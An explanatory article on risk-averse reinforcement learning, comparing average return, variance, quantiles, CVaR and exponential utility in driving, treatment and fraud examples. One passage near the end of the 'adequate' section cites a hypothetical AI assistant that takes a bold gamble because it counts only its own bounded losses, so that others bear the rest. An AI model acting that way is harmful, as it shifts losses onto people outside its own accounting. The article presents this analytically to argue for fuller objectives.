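# Risk-averse decision-making in autonomous driving, medical treatment and fraud detection

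## What do risk-neutral and risk-averse mean?

Many machines that learn to act use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system chooses a sequence of actions and training adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow. The usual aim in RL is the best average result. A system with that aim is risk-neutral, meaning it chooses the option with the higher average even if that option occasionally fails badly. A risk-averse system accepts a lower average to make bad outcomes rarer or milder. Researchers have studied risk aversion for self-driving cars, medical treatment and fraud detection because a single failure there can cause a crash, kill a patient or empty an account.

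The ideas come from operations research, control engineering, finance and RL. Each field has its own notation, so the same symbol can mean opposite things in two papers.

### One car trip as a decision process

The standard model in RL is the Markov decision process, which a self-driving car can illustrate. The car's state at each moment includes its position and speed, the vehicles around it and the colour of the light ahead. The system picks an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. A new state follows, partly by chance, since the van in front may pull out. The system also receives a reward at each step, a number that engineers have chosen in advance, such as 1 point for a minute of smooth progress or minus 40 for hitting something. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action.

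A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation. The most general policies may use the whole history of the trip and may choose at random. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that random choice is awkward in health care, where somebody has to explain to practitioners why a random number generator played a part in choosing the treatment.

The return is the total reward of one run:

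G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. On a short trip γ can be 1, which makes the return the sum of the rewards.

The same model covers medical treatment and fraud detection. A driving system chooses steering and speed many times a second. A treatment system repeatedly chooses the patient's next drug or dose, given the latest measurements. A fraud-screening system decides whether to approve each payment, block it or refer it to a human reviewer. Defining the reward takes some thought in each case. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) suggest two penalties for blood cancer treatment: one at each step for the size of the dose, and a final one if healthy blood cells end the cycle outside their desired range.

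The same car with the same policy on the same road will get different returns on different evenings. *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, a set of lecture slides by Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), shows how the returns from many trips form a distribution. A different policy gives a different distribution. To compare policies, we must reduce each distribution to a single number, and the rule for doing so is called a risk measure. The risk-neutral rule is to take the average. At the other extreme, a designer can consider only the worst possible outcome. Wang and Chapman describe these as "a future of averages and a future of misfortune", and place risk aversion between them.

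### Average, variance, quantile and CVaR

Suppose the trip home ends at a narrow gateway. The drive earns 10 points, and clipping the gatepost costs 40. Of 100 equally likely trips, 95 go cleanly and return 10, and 5 end against the post and return −30. (Real cars hit things far less often. The round numbers keep the arithmetic short.)

The average is (95 × 10 − 5 × 30) / 100 = 8.

Variance is the average squared distance from that average. Here 95 outcomes lie 2 points above it and 5 lie 38 points below, so the variance is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1,444 = 76. Squaring removes the sign, so variance treats an outcome above the average the same as one equally far below it. If 95 trips returned 6 and 5 returned 46, the average would again be 8 and the variance again 76, even though no outcome would be bad. Wang and Chapman raise this objection to variance in flood control, where only water above the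 average level does harm.

The quantile at level α is the smallest value x such that at least a share α of outcomes is x or lower. The 10% quantile here is 10, because the five bad trips make up only 5% of the total. It would still be 10 if the gatepost penalty were 4,000 points. In finance the quantile is called value at risk (VaR). Among other criticisms, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) object in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that VaR does not reflect the size of the damage.

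Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. To compute it, sort the outcomes from worst to best, cut off the worst share, and average what is in it:

- At 5%, the worst five trips all return −30, so CVaR is −30.
- At 10%, the worst ten trips are five at −30 and five at 10. They sum to −100, so CVaR is −10.
- At 100%, every trip counts, and CVaR is the ordinary average, 8.

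The car could instead park in the street, which loses 3 points for the walk and returns 7 every time. A risk-neutral system drives through the gateway, since 8 beats 7. A system that maximises CVaR at 5% parks in the street, since 7 beats −30. Raising the level α makes the system less cautious and brings it closer to risk-neutral. For any level from 5% up, the gateway's CVaR in this example equals 10 − 2/α, so the system chooses the gateway only when α is above two thirds. Choosing α is a judgement about how much a scrape matters.

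*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulated maze with the same structure. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The average loss to the guard over all crossings is therefore 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose through the extra steps of the long route. The short route therefore has the best average return, while the long route has the best CVaR.

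### When outcomes tie

Many papers define CVaR as the average of the returns at or below the quantile. For a smooth distribution this equals the average of the worst share of returns, but in the gateway example the two differ. The average over the worst ten trips is −10. The 10% quantile is 10, and all 100 trips return 10 or less, so the average at or below the quantile is 8, the plain average of all trips. Averaging only the returns strictly below the quantile does not give −10 either, because only the five scrapes count and their average is −30.

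The trouble is that 95 outcomes tie at exactly 10 and only five of them belong in the worst tenth. Acerbi and Tasche, who call the same quantity expected shortfall, give a formula that takes in just the right number. Writing q for the quantile, it is

CVaR = (1/α) × [ (sum of probability × return over outcomes at or below q) + q × (α − probability of an outcome at or below q) ].

At 10%, the sum over all outcomes is 8. The second term is 10 × (0.1 − 1) = −9, which removes the surplus ties. That leaves −1, and dividing by 0.1 gives −10. The abstract of a talk, *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, describes this step by saying that CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile.

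Acerbi and Tasche also prove that CVaR, computed this way, changes smoothly with α. When α rises from 5% to 6%, CVaR moves from −30 to about −23, but the shortcut, which averages the outcomes at or below the quantile, jumps from −30 to 8. A designer using the shortcut would turn a very cautious system into a risk-neutral one by raising α one percentage point.

Ties are common in practice because most runs are uneventful. Greenberg and colleagues report that, for one standard method in their maze, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the target nor the guard and so scored the same. Their written definition of CVaR is the shortcut definition, but the algorithms they describe take the worst αN of N runs, which fits the worst-share definition, so the error is mostly in the wording.

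### Signs and levels

Before comparing figures across papers, readers need to check whether the quantity is a return, where higher is better, or a loss or cost, where lower is better. They also need to check whether the level is the share of bad outcomes or the share of all other outcomes.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, measure losses and use levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which name the rest: their 0.95 is about the worst 5%. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, measure returns, but with them too the level names the rest. Wang and Chapman measure costs and let α name the bad share. The worst ten trips through the gateway would therefore appear in five different ways:

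| Source | Quantity | Level names | The worst 10% of gateway trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | Loss | The rest | CVaR at 0.90 is 10 |
| Wang and Chapman | Cost | The bad share | CVaR at 0.10 is 10 |
| Acerbi and Tasche | Return, with the sign of the result reversed | The bad share | Expected shortfall at 0.10 is 10 |
| Greenberg and colleagues | Return | The bad share | CVaR at 0.10 is −10 (8 if one takes the formula literally) |
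| Benyamine and colleagues | Return | The rest | CVaR at 0.90 is −10 |

With returns as the quantity and α as the bad share, every row becomes CVaR at 10%, equal to −10.

Even a single paper can use both meanings of α. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the first formula for CVaR averages the costs above the 1 − α quantile, so α is the share of worst outcomes being averaged. A second formula, a few lines later, counts only outcomes beyond the α quantile and divides by 1 − α, so α is the share left out. At α = 0.05, the first formula covers the worst 5% of outcomes and the second covers the worst 95%.

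### Chance uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

*R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable RL, explains that returns vary because the process is random or because the system does not know the true state of the world. Chance (aleatoric) uncertainty is the randomness that remains even for someone who knows every probability. For example, a car that has correctly learned that it hits a gatepost on 5% of approaches still cannot tell whether it will hit the gatepost on the next one. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. A hospital with records of only a dozen patients over ninety does not know how often a drug harms people of that age, and more records would reduce this uncertainty.

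Benyamine and colleagues mention health care and vehicle routing as fields where the probabilities are uncertain, and they treat those probabilities as random too. Each draw is one full set of probabilities. They calculate the policy's average return under each set, which evens out the effect of chance, and then apply a risk measure across those averages.

The gateway numbers can describe either situation. If the 100 outcomes are trips, a fleet that makes the trip a thousand times will hit the gatepost about fifty times. If they are 100 equally plausible guesses about the world, the car always gets through in 95 of them and always hits the post in the other 5. The fleet will then probably never hit the post, but there is a 5% chance that it hits it on every trip. CVaR at 5% is −30 in both cases, but the right response differs. In the second case, a few test drives would show whether the car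 gets through, but in the first they would not reduce the risk.

The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are not used uniformly either. Greenberg and colleagues call the conditions of the environment, such as the guard in the maze, epistemic, and the agent's own actions aleatoric. On the usual definition the guard is aleatoric, since every run draws it afresh with the same 20% probability.

### Origins

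Wang and Chapman trace the study of attitudes to risk back to Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 about utility, the idea that two people can value the same outcome differently. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz made variance the measure of risk in choosing investments. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, brought risk aversion into sequential decisions. They assumed an exponential utility function, under which decision-makers stay equally risk-averse however much they have already gained. They then looked for the policy with the highest certain equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount the decision-maker would accept in place of the gamble. When risk aversion is mild, this is close to the average return minus a multiple of the variance. Their approach was a departure because criteria for Markov decision processes had historically been risk-neutral, as Jaquette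 (1976) remarked in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*.

According to Wang and Chapman, exponential utility remained the usual choice until the early 2000s. It is easier to optimise than CVaR because the best next action depends on the past only through the current state, whereas the computation for CVaR generally has to keep track of what has happened so far. In their simulation of a stormwater system, which used code not written for speed, optimising exponential utility took 10 minutes and optimising CVaR took 136 hours, both on 30 processor cores.

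CVaR came from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev, whose manuscript of 1999 appeared in a journal in 2000, found a way to optimise it without first working out the quantile. In terms of returns, CVaR at level α is the largest value that

s − (1/α) × (average of the shortfall of G below s)

can take over all numbers s. For the gateway at 10%, s = 0 gives −15 and s = 10 gives −10, which is the maximum. When a finite list of scenarios stands in for the future, the problem can reduce to linear programming, which computers solve easily even for large portfolios. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested the method on a portfolio of large-company shares, small-company shares and government bonds, and noted that it could serve outside finance. They assumed that no outcomes tie and left that case to a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), which covers distributions with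 discrete outcomes.

Machine learning adopted these tools gradually. Wang and Chapman credit Matthias Heger with introducing several risk measures to the field in 1994. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh date RL work on exponential utility from 2001, and the earliest RL paper on CVaR they list is from 2014.

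## Why is the best average result not enough?

The case for using the average return in high-stakes work is stronger than papers on risk-averse RL often suggest in their openings. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025), for example, calls the average inadequate for many uses in medical treatment, finance and transport. Some of the usual objections are about badly chosen rewards or too little data, which a risk measure alone does not fix.

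### The case for the average

An average varies less when it is taken over many independent cases. One trip through the narrow gateway returns either 10 or −30, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 8.7 points. Over 10,000 independent trips, the standard deviation of the average return is a hundred times smaller, about 0.09. A fleet owner can therefore count on an average close to 8 points a trip from the gateway, compared with 7 from parking in the street. An owner who maximises CVaR at 5% would choose the street for a single trip, but would choose the gateway when considering the fleet's average return, which has a CVaR of about 7.8.

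One objection to risk aversion is that it can lead to more deaths when the same choice is made many times. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma (2022) imagines a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it kills the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many human drivers to make the risk-averse choice and stay in lane, because that rules out killing two people, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral. But if a manufacturer has to decide 100,000 such cases at once, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

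Thoma's other example is a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Over 100 independent emergencies, the certain option saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. The same calculation applies to a health service that sets one treatment policy for thousands of patients. If the cases are independent and the probabilities are right, the policy with the lowest average number of deaths will almost certainly lead to the fewest deaths.

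Decision theory offers a more general argument. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility. The person must be able to compare any two gambles. If they prefer gamble A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C, and some chance mix of A and C must be exactly as good to them as B. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the fourth condition, independence, with a coin toss: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer "heads an apple, tails chocolate" to "heads a banana, tails chocolate".

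The theorem is compatible with caution. Thoma mentions someone who would rather have £100 for certain than an even chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. If this person's utility is the square root of the amount in pounds, the certain £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an average utility of 8.7, so the cautious choice maximises average utility. A defender of averages can therefore tell designers to include their attitude to risk in the utilities and keep the rest of the method unchanged.

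As Thoma points out, how much von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves depends on what "utility" means. Many economists use the word for whatever numbers reproduce a person's consistent choices. In that sense, the theorem allows any degree of caution and does not support risk neutrality about lives. Designers of AI systems usually mean a measure of how far the system has achieved its goals. If every life counts the same, this measure rises by the same amount with each life saved, so maximising its average rules out caution about lives. But the theorem does not prove that we should maximise the average of this measure, which is a further moral assumption.

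CVaR, however, breaks the independence condition. At a level of 10%, parking in the street scores 7 and the gateway scores −10. Now suppose there is an even chance that a flood ruins the trip whichever plan the car has, with a return of −30. The worst tenth of trips are then all floods, so both plans score −30 and CVaR no longer favours the street. This is a defect, because a system that maximises CVaR can become indifferent to harm it could still prevent when worse outcomes from other causes fill the tail.

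Constrained objectives, which maximise the average return while keeping harm under a limit, can also violate the condition, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a designer allows crashes on at most 1% of trips. Policy A crashes on 0.5% and averages 7 points, while policy B crashes on 1.5% and averages 9, so the designer must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss before each trip decides whether the car uses the chosen policy or a crash-free one that averages 5. Mixing B with the crash-free policy leads to crashes on 0.75% of trips and averages 7 points, while mixing A with it averages 6. The designer therefore switches to B, even though the coin toss changed both options in the same way.

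### Who bears the loss?

The most familiar objection to relying on averages is that a good average does not help the person who dies. A manufacturer can average its results over 100,000 lane changes, but a patient who dies during their only course of treatment does not benefit when it later succeeds in other patients.

In Thoma's lane example, three people are in danger. Someone who does not know which of the three they will be has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes lanes. A potential victim who wants to live should therefore favour the policy with the fewest deaths on average, provided that the risk falls evenly.

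Harm often falls unevenly. Thoma notes that maximising average utility makes no distinction between harming one particular person for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people to harm, though the coin toss seems fairer. A return can also add up benefits and harms that go to different people. If the reward counts minutes saved, a few minutes for each of a million passengers can outweigh a death, even though the person who died gets none of the minutes. The objection in such cases is that the trade is unfair, and replacing the average with CVaR may change the result without making the trade fairer.

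Thoma's own answer depends on whom the machine acts for. A car that acts for its owner should handle risk as the owner would after reflection, and many owners are risk-averse. Reasonable people differ about how much risk to accept, so the manufacturer could let owners set the car's level of caution. Alternatively, it could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a principle the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended for choices made on behalf of others. A car that acts for its manufacturer or for a regulator should be risk-neutral in each case, because this almost certainly gives a better total result across all cases.

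Thoma does not choose between the two answers, since both have drawbacks. Acting for owners almost certainly means more deaths overall, while acting for the regulator means that owners have to live with choices they would not have made. The two sides also cannot settle the matter the way drivers might settle a traffic jam, with a common rule that benefits everyone, because a risk-averse owner does not regard the risk-neutral rule as a gain.

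The manufacturer's view seems stronger when the only question is how many strangers die, because the manufacturer decides all the cases at once. It is less convincing when a patient is choosing between treatments. A patient who gives up a little average benefit to avoid a small chance of disaster is making a decision about their own life, and it is hard to see why the hospital should overrule it to improve the total benefit across its patients.

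### How bad is a crash?

Thoma's examples count deaths, so it is clear what to average. In RL, engineers choose the rewards, often with little to guide them. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from published research on self-driving cars. In nine cases they could compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway with leaving the car parked. In seven of those, the crash received a higher return than staying parked.

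They also worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. In the gateway example, if staying at home returns 0, driving is worthwhile as long as the car hits the post on fewer than one trip in four. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

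Recent work still sets such numbers by hand. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. On these final rewards alone, a car that arrived on 40% of its trips and hit a pedestrian on the other 60% would score higher on average than one that never moved. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which presents a driving benchmark, draws the fixed part of the collision penalty at random between 0 and 3 during training, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

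Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. A system that has barely learned to steer will crash a lot, and if the penalty is heavy, it can learn never to set off. Knox and colleagues accept this but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

An experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much can depend on the number chosen. It simulates a car that has to cross a map of 100 by 120 cells. The shortest route goes through a belt of hazardous cells twelve rows deep, and each hazardous cell has a 1.2% chance of causing a crash. The car loses 1 point for each step, gains 300 for reaching the goal, and loses 40 if it crashes, which ends the trip.

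| Route | Steps | Chance of a crash | Return without a crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 91 | 1 − 0.988¹² ≈ 0.135 | 209 | 169.4 |
| Detour | 136 | 0 | 164 | 164 |

A risk-neutral car takes the shortcut and crashes on more than one trip in eight. But the shortcut's average score is only 5.4 points higher than the detour's. Each extra point on the crash penalty lowers the shortcut's average by 0.135 points, so raising the penalty by 5.4 / 0.135 = 40 points would eliminate its lead. The risk-neutral car would therefore take the detour if the crash penalty were more than 80 points instead of 40.

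This supports the defender of averages, because maximising the average can produce the safer route without a risk measure. Anyone who finds the shortcut outrageous is probably thinking of a crash much worse than the one modelled here, where the penalty equals only the lost trip plus 40 extra steps of driving. The remedy is to set a penalty that reflects the actual harm of a crash and keep maximising the average.

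Sensitivity to the crash penalty is also a reason not to rely on the average, because nobody knows the penalty that precisely. A trip that ends in a crash returns about −85 on average, which is 294 points below a clean run on the shortcut. Making the crash 40 points worse increases that loss by only 14%. CVaR at 10%, the average return over the worst tenth of trips, is much less sensitive to the penalty. The worst tenth of shortcut trips are all crashes, so the detour has the better CVaR as long as crashes return less than 164 on average.

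The same insensitivity is a fault when the harm is small. Suppose the hazard only scratched the paint and a trip with a scratch returned 150. A car maximising CVaR at 10% would still take the detour, even though the shortcut would average 201, 37 points more per trip. With CVaR, the designer doesn't have to assign an exact value to a crash but does have to choose the level α, which can be just as much of a guess.

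### When the estimated probabilities are wrong

Thoma assumes that the machine can assign precise probabilities and that the cases are independent. If all the cars in a fleet rely on the same wrong estimate, their failures are not independent and do not average out over more trips. The same is true in the gateway example if the car either always gets through or always hits the post.

Löhr and colleagues tested what happens when a car has to plan from limited records. This is offline learning: the car cannot try out the hazard for itself. On the large map the records contained 10,000 visits to every safe cell, while the number of visits to each hazardous cell varied from 1 to 400. The researchers compared three agents:

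- The risk-neutral agent uses the best estimate of each cell's crash probability, which is the share of recorded visits that ended in a crash, and maximises the average return.
- The CVaR agent uses the same best estimates but maximises CVaR at 10%.
- The credal agent also aims at CVaR at 10%, but it replaces each estimate with a range of plausible probabilities and plans for the worst value in the range. ("Credal" is the technical term for such a set of probabilities.)

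The range contains every crash probability that makes the records at least 15% as likely as the best estimate does. If a cell has no crash in k recorded visits, the best estimate is 0, but the top of the range is 1 − 0.15^(1/k). That is 85% after one visit, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty.

The risk-neutral agent took the shortcut no matter how many records it had, and crashed on about 13% of trips. The CVaR agent did the same with up to 67 visits per hazardous cell. At 90 visits it still crossed the hazard in 73% of repetitions, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The credal agent took the detour from the first visit and never crashed. The pattern was the same on a smaller map, where 27% of trips on the direct route end in a crash.

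The CVaR agent fails even though its objective is very strict. With these rewards, it should accept the shortcut only if the chance of a crash on the whole route is below about 1.5%, and the true chance is nine times that. It fails because its estimates are inaccurate. After 67 visits, a cell with a 1.2% crash probability still has a 45% chance of having no recorded crashes. An agent looking for a way through the belt will tend to choose cells where no crash happened to occur, so its estimated distribution has no tail to avoid. Changing the risk measure cannot correct this, since every risk measure is calculated from the estimated distribution.

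While records are scarce, the range keeps the credal agent out of the belt. Once they are plentiful, the range shrinks towards the true 1.2%, and the risk measure, CVaR, leads the agent to reject the shortcut. Löhr and colleagues did not include a risk-neutral agent with ranges, which would have shown how much the ranges achieve without CVaR.

The credal agent also had a detour with excellent records, an advantage that a real car might lack. Even with 10,000 visits per safe cell, the agent's worst-case assumptions add up to a 2.5% chance of a crash on the detour. If both routes were poorly recorded, the agent would have no safe choice. If the belt were harmless, it would keep taking the detour, losing 45 points a trip, until the records were long enough to rule out the danger.

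In a simulated hospital, Löhr and colleagues found that a CVaR rule with a single estimate can also be too cautious. The system sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis, 6 to 8 for an unnecessary precaution, and at most 2 for appropriate care. Sepsis cases were rare in the training data, and some resembled healthy patients. Compared with a risk-neutral system, the credal method cut the average penalty in the worst tenth of cases from 10.2 to 6.7, while the overall average rose from 1.63 to 1.97. The CVaR rule with a single estimate also lowered the worst penalties, but it roughly tripled the overall average because it admitted nearly everyone to intensive care. A real hospital that did this would soon run out of beds and have to turn patients away.

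### What a reward per step cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that designers generally can't build caution into the rewards of ordinary RL in the way that the square root built it into money. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. If two such rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, then the return under one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the return under the other. A risk-averse utility keeps the order of the runs but is a nonlinear function of the return, so no Markovian reward can reproduce it. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities, which are the usual ones.

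The underlying reason is that whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the system has already gained, which an ordinary reward doesn't take into account. In a small example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first awards 0 or 1 point, and then the system chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. The objective is the average total minus a multiple of its variance. Always taking the point gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 makes the total exactly 1 every time. If the multiple is above 2, the second plan is better, but the system can follow it only if it remembers the first result.

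Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions guarantee a utility for each complete history. The reward for a step can then be the change in that utility, but computing it may require the whole history. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition for the reward to depend only on the latest step. When the same first step precedes two different futures, the difference in value between those futures must shrink by a factor, called the discount factor, that depends only on that step. The variance example breaks this condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a particular task has one.

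Skalse and Abate's result has limits, most of which they state themselves. It covers all conceivable runs, but many of those are impossible in a particular environment, so a suitable reward may exist there. Finding that reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and it may fail in a different one. They also require the reward to rank all policies correctly because, they argue, training rarely finds the best policy. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy come out best, a suitable reward always exists, provided the policy needs no memory and makes no random choices.

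A standard workaround is to give the system the missing memory. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how Bäuerle and Ott added the running total of rewards to the state to optimise CVaR. With the total in the state, a designer can replace the step-by-step rewards with a single reward at the end of a run, equal to the utility of the total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats CVaR and the probability of exceeding a threshold in a similar way, as averages of a suitable function of the return. Löhr and colleagues' agents keep a step count for the same purpose.

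So the expected-utility argument is consistent with the limits of per-step rewards. Those limits show that adjusting the penalty for each step is not always enough and that the system may need more memory, which adds computation, as it did for the stormwater system.

### When is a risk-neutral objective adequate?

The average is a sound aim when the total over many independent cases is what matters. Losses on separate card payments may come close to this, provided no single fraudster is behind many of them. The average is also a sound aim only if no single failure can end the series, because someone who does not reach the later cases cannot benefit from good results in them.

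The return has to include the whole loss, even the part that falls on other people. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives an example of an AI assistant with a budget of 10 points. Its boldest action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average of 4.5. A more moderate action averages 7. But the assistant cannot lose more than its budget, so if the bold action fails, others bear the remaining 90 points of the loss. If the assistant counts only its own losses, the bold action averages 9 and the moderate one 8, so it chooses the bold one.

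The rewards do not have to be exact, but no plausible error in them should change the decision. Designers can check this with the calculation from the large map, by working out how much worse a failure would have to be to reverse the choice and whether their figure could be wrong by that much. The probabilities need a similar check, especially in dangerous states that the records rarely cover. For those states, the planner can use a range of probabilities, or the designer can collect more data where that is safe.

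Finally, the average is the right objective only if the designer's aim can be expressed as a sum of rewards, with the running total added to the state if necessary. If the designer cares about the worst tenth of individual trips for its own sake, correcting the rewards or probabilities will not make the average the right objective.

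## How does catastrophic risk differ from ordinary variance?

The simplest way to make a system cautious is to penalise variance. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, starts from the average return minus β times the variance of the return, where β sets the degree of caution. *A Convex Programming Approach to Data-Driven Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Mazouchi and colleagues, 2021), written with self-driving cars in mind, defines risk aversion as a preference for outcomes with less variance.

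A variance penalty can fail to distinguish ordinary variation from the risk of a catastrophic failure, meaning a rare, severe outcome that later good outcomes cannot undo. Suppose policy A returns 90 or 110 with equal chance, while policy B returns 100.1 except once in 10,000 runs, when it returns about −900. Both average 100. A's returns are always 10 points from the average, so its variance is 100. B's bad run is about 1,000 points from the average, which adds about 1,000² / 10,000, or 100, to its variance and accounts for nearly all of it. The penalty is therefore about the same for both policies, whatever its weight β.

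| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Variance | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at 5% | 90 | 98.1 |
| CVaR at 1% | 90 | 90.1 |
| CVaR at 0.01% | 90 | −900 |

A system that maximises CVaR at 5% does worse than fail to separate them: it chooses the policy with the catastrophe.

### Good surprises also raise the variance

Variance counts good surprises as heavily as bad ones. Policy B's mirror image returns 99.9 except once in 10,000 runs, when it returns 1,100. It also has an average of 100 and a variance of 100.

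A variance penalty can even reject a policy that never does worse than the alternative. Suppose one policy always returns 100 and another returns 100 or 140 with equal chance. The second averages 120 and has a variance of 400, so with β = 0.1 it scores 120 − 40 = 80, below the first policy's 100. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes risk measures from measures of variability for reasons of this kind. A measure of variability describes only the spread, so adding the same amount to every outcome leaves it unchanged, and a car that crashes in exactly the same way on every trip has a variance of zero.

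One remedy is semivariance, which counts only the squared deviations below the average. It is 50 for policy A, about 100 for policy B and 0.01 for B's mirror image. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) recommends the square root of semivariance, called the semi-deviation, over the standard deviation because the semi-deviation doesn't penalize better-than-average outcomes.

Luo and colleagues trained systems with nine measures of variability and found that variance made training unstable. CVaR deviation (the average minus CVaR) and Gini deviation (half the average gap between two independent runs) gave the most consistent results. Yet policy B is less risky than policy A by both measures. The Gini deviation is 5 for A and 0.1 for B, and the CVaR deviation at 5% is 10 for A and 1.9 for B. Neither measure squares the deviations, which may help training but also means that a rare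 extreme hardly affects them.

### Rare events disappear inside the tail

If an event has probability p, smaller than the level α, and returns D points less than a normal run, it lowers CVaR by D × p/α. For policy B at 5%, the reduction is 1,000 × 0.0001 / 0.05 = 2 points. It is this small because the worst 5% of B's runs contain 499 normal runs for every catastrophe. The catastrophe would have to be more than five times as bad for A to have the higher CVaR at 5%.

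The ranking reverses when α falls just below 1%. At 0.01%, the tail contains only the catastrophic runs, so CVaR equals their average loss. A tail measure greatly understates the severity of an event whose probability is far below α.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 1% averages the losses in the worst 1% of outcomes, but fatal crashes are far rarer than that. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the human rate at about one fatal event per 100 million miles, or one in 10 million trips if each trip is ten miles long. The worst 1% of trips then contains 100,000 trips for each fatal one, so CVaR at 1% mostly measures delays and scrapes. A designer could lower the cutoff to one in 10 million, but then hardly any of the recorded trips would help to estimate CVaR. Liu and Feng call this lack of information the "curse of rarity". One response is extreme value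 theory, which extrapolates from recorded bad outcomes to worse ones.

Han and colleagues use the exponential objective of Howard and Matheson, which is more sensitive to rare disasters than a variance penalty. For a return G, the certain equivalent is −(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(−λG)), where λ sets the degree of caution. The usual approximation is the average minus λ/2 times the variance. With λ = 0.01, the approximation gives 99.5 for both policies, but the exact figures are 99.5 for A and −16 for B. With λ = 0.001, the exact figures differ by only 0.02 points. An exponential objective can therefore penalize B's catastrophe heavily, but only if the designer has chosen λ with losses of that size in mind.

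### Some losses end the series

About ten normal runs make up for policy B's −900 if it represents a repair bill, but no number of runs can make up for a death. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as an error that cannot be repaired, and note that a car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later. In medicine, the harm may become irreversible before the patient dies, at a dead-end, which is a state from which failure is certain whatever the doctors do.

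Small risks of ruin add up over repeated runs. If each run carries an independent 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving n runs is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% for 1,000 runs and less than 1% for 5,000. The average gain per run does not appear in the formula, so a higher gain cannot improve the chance of survival.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent maximises the product of the payoffs instead of their sum, so safe rounds can't make up for one that is certain to be fatal. For example, 1,000 rounds with a 99.9% chance of survival in each have the same sum, 999, as 999 perfectly safe rounds and one certain to be fatal, but the products are about 0.37 and 0.

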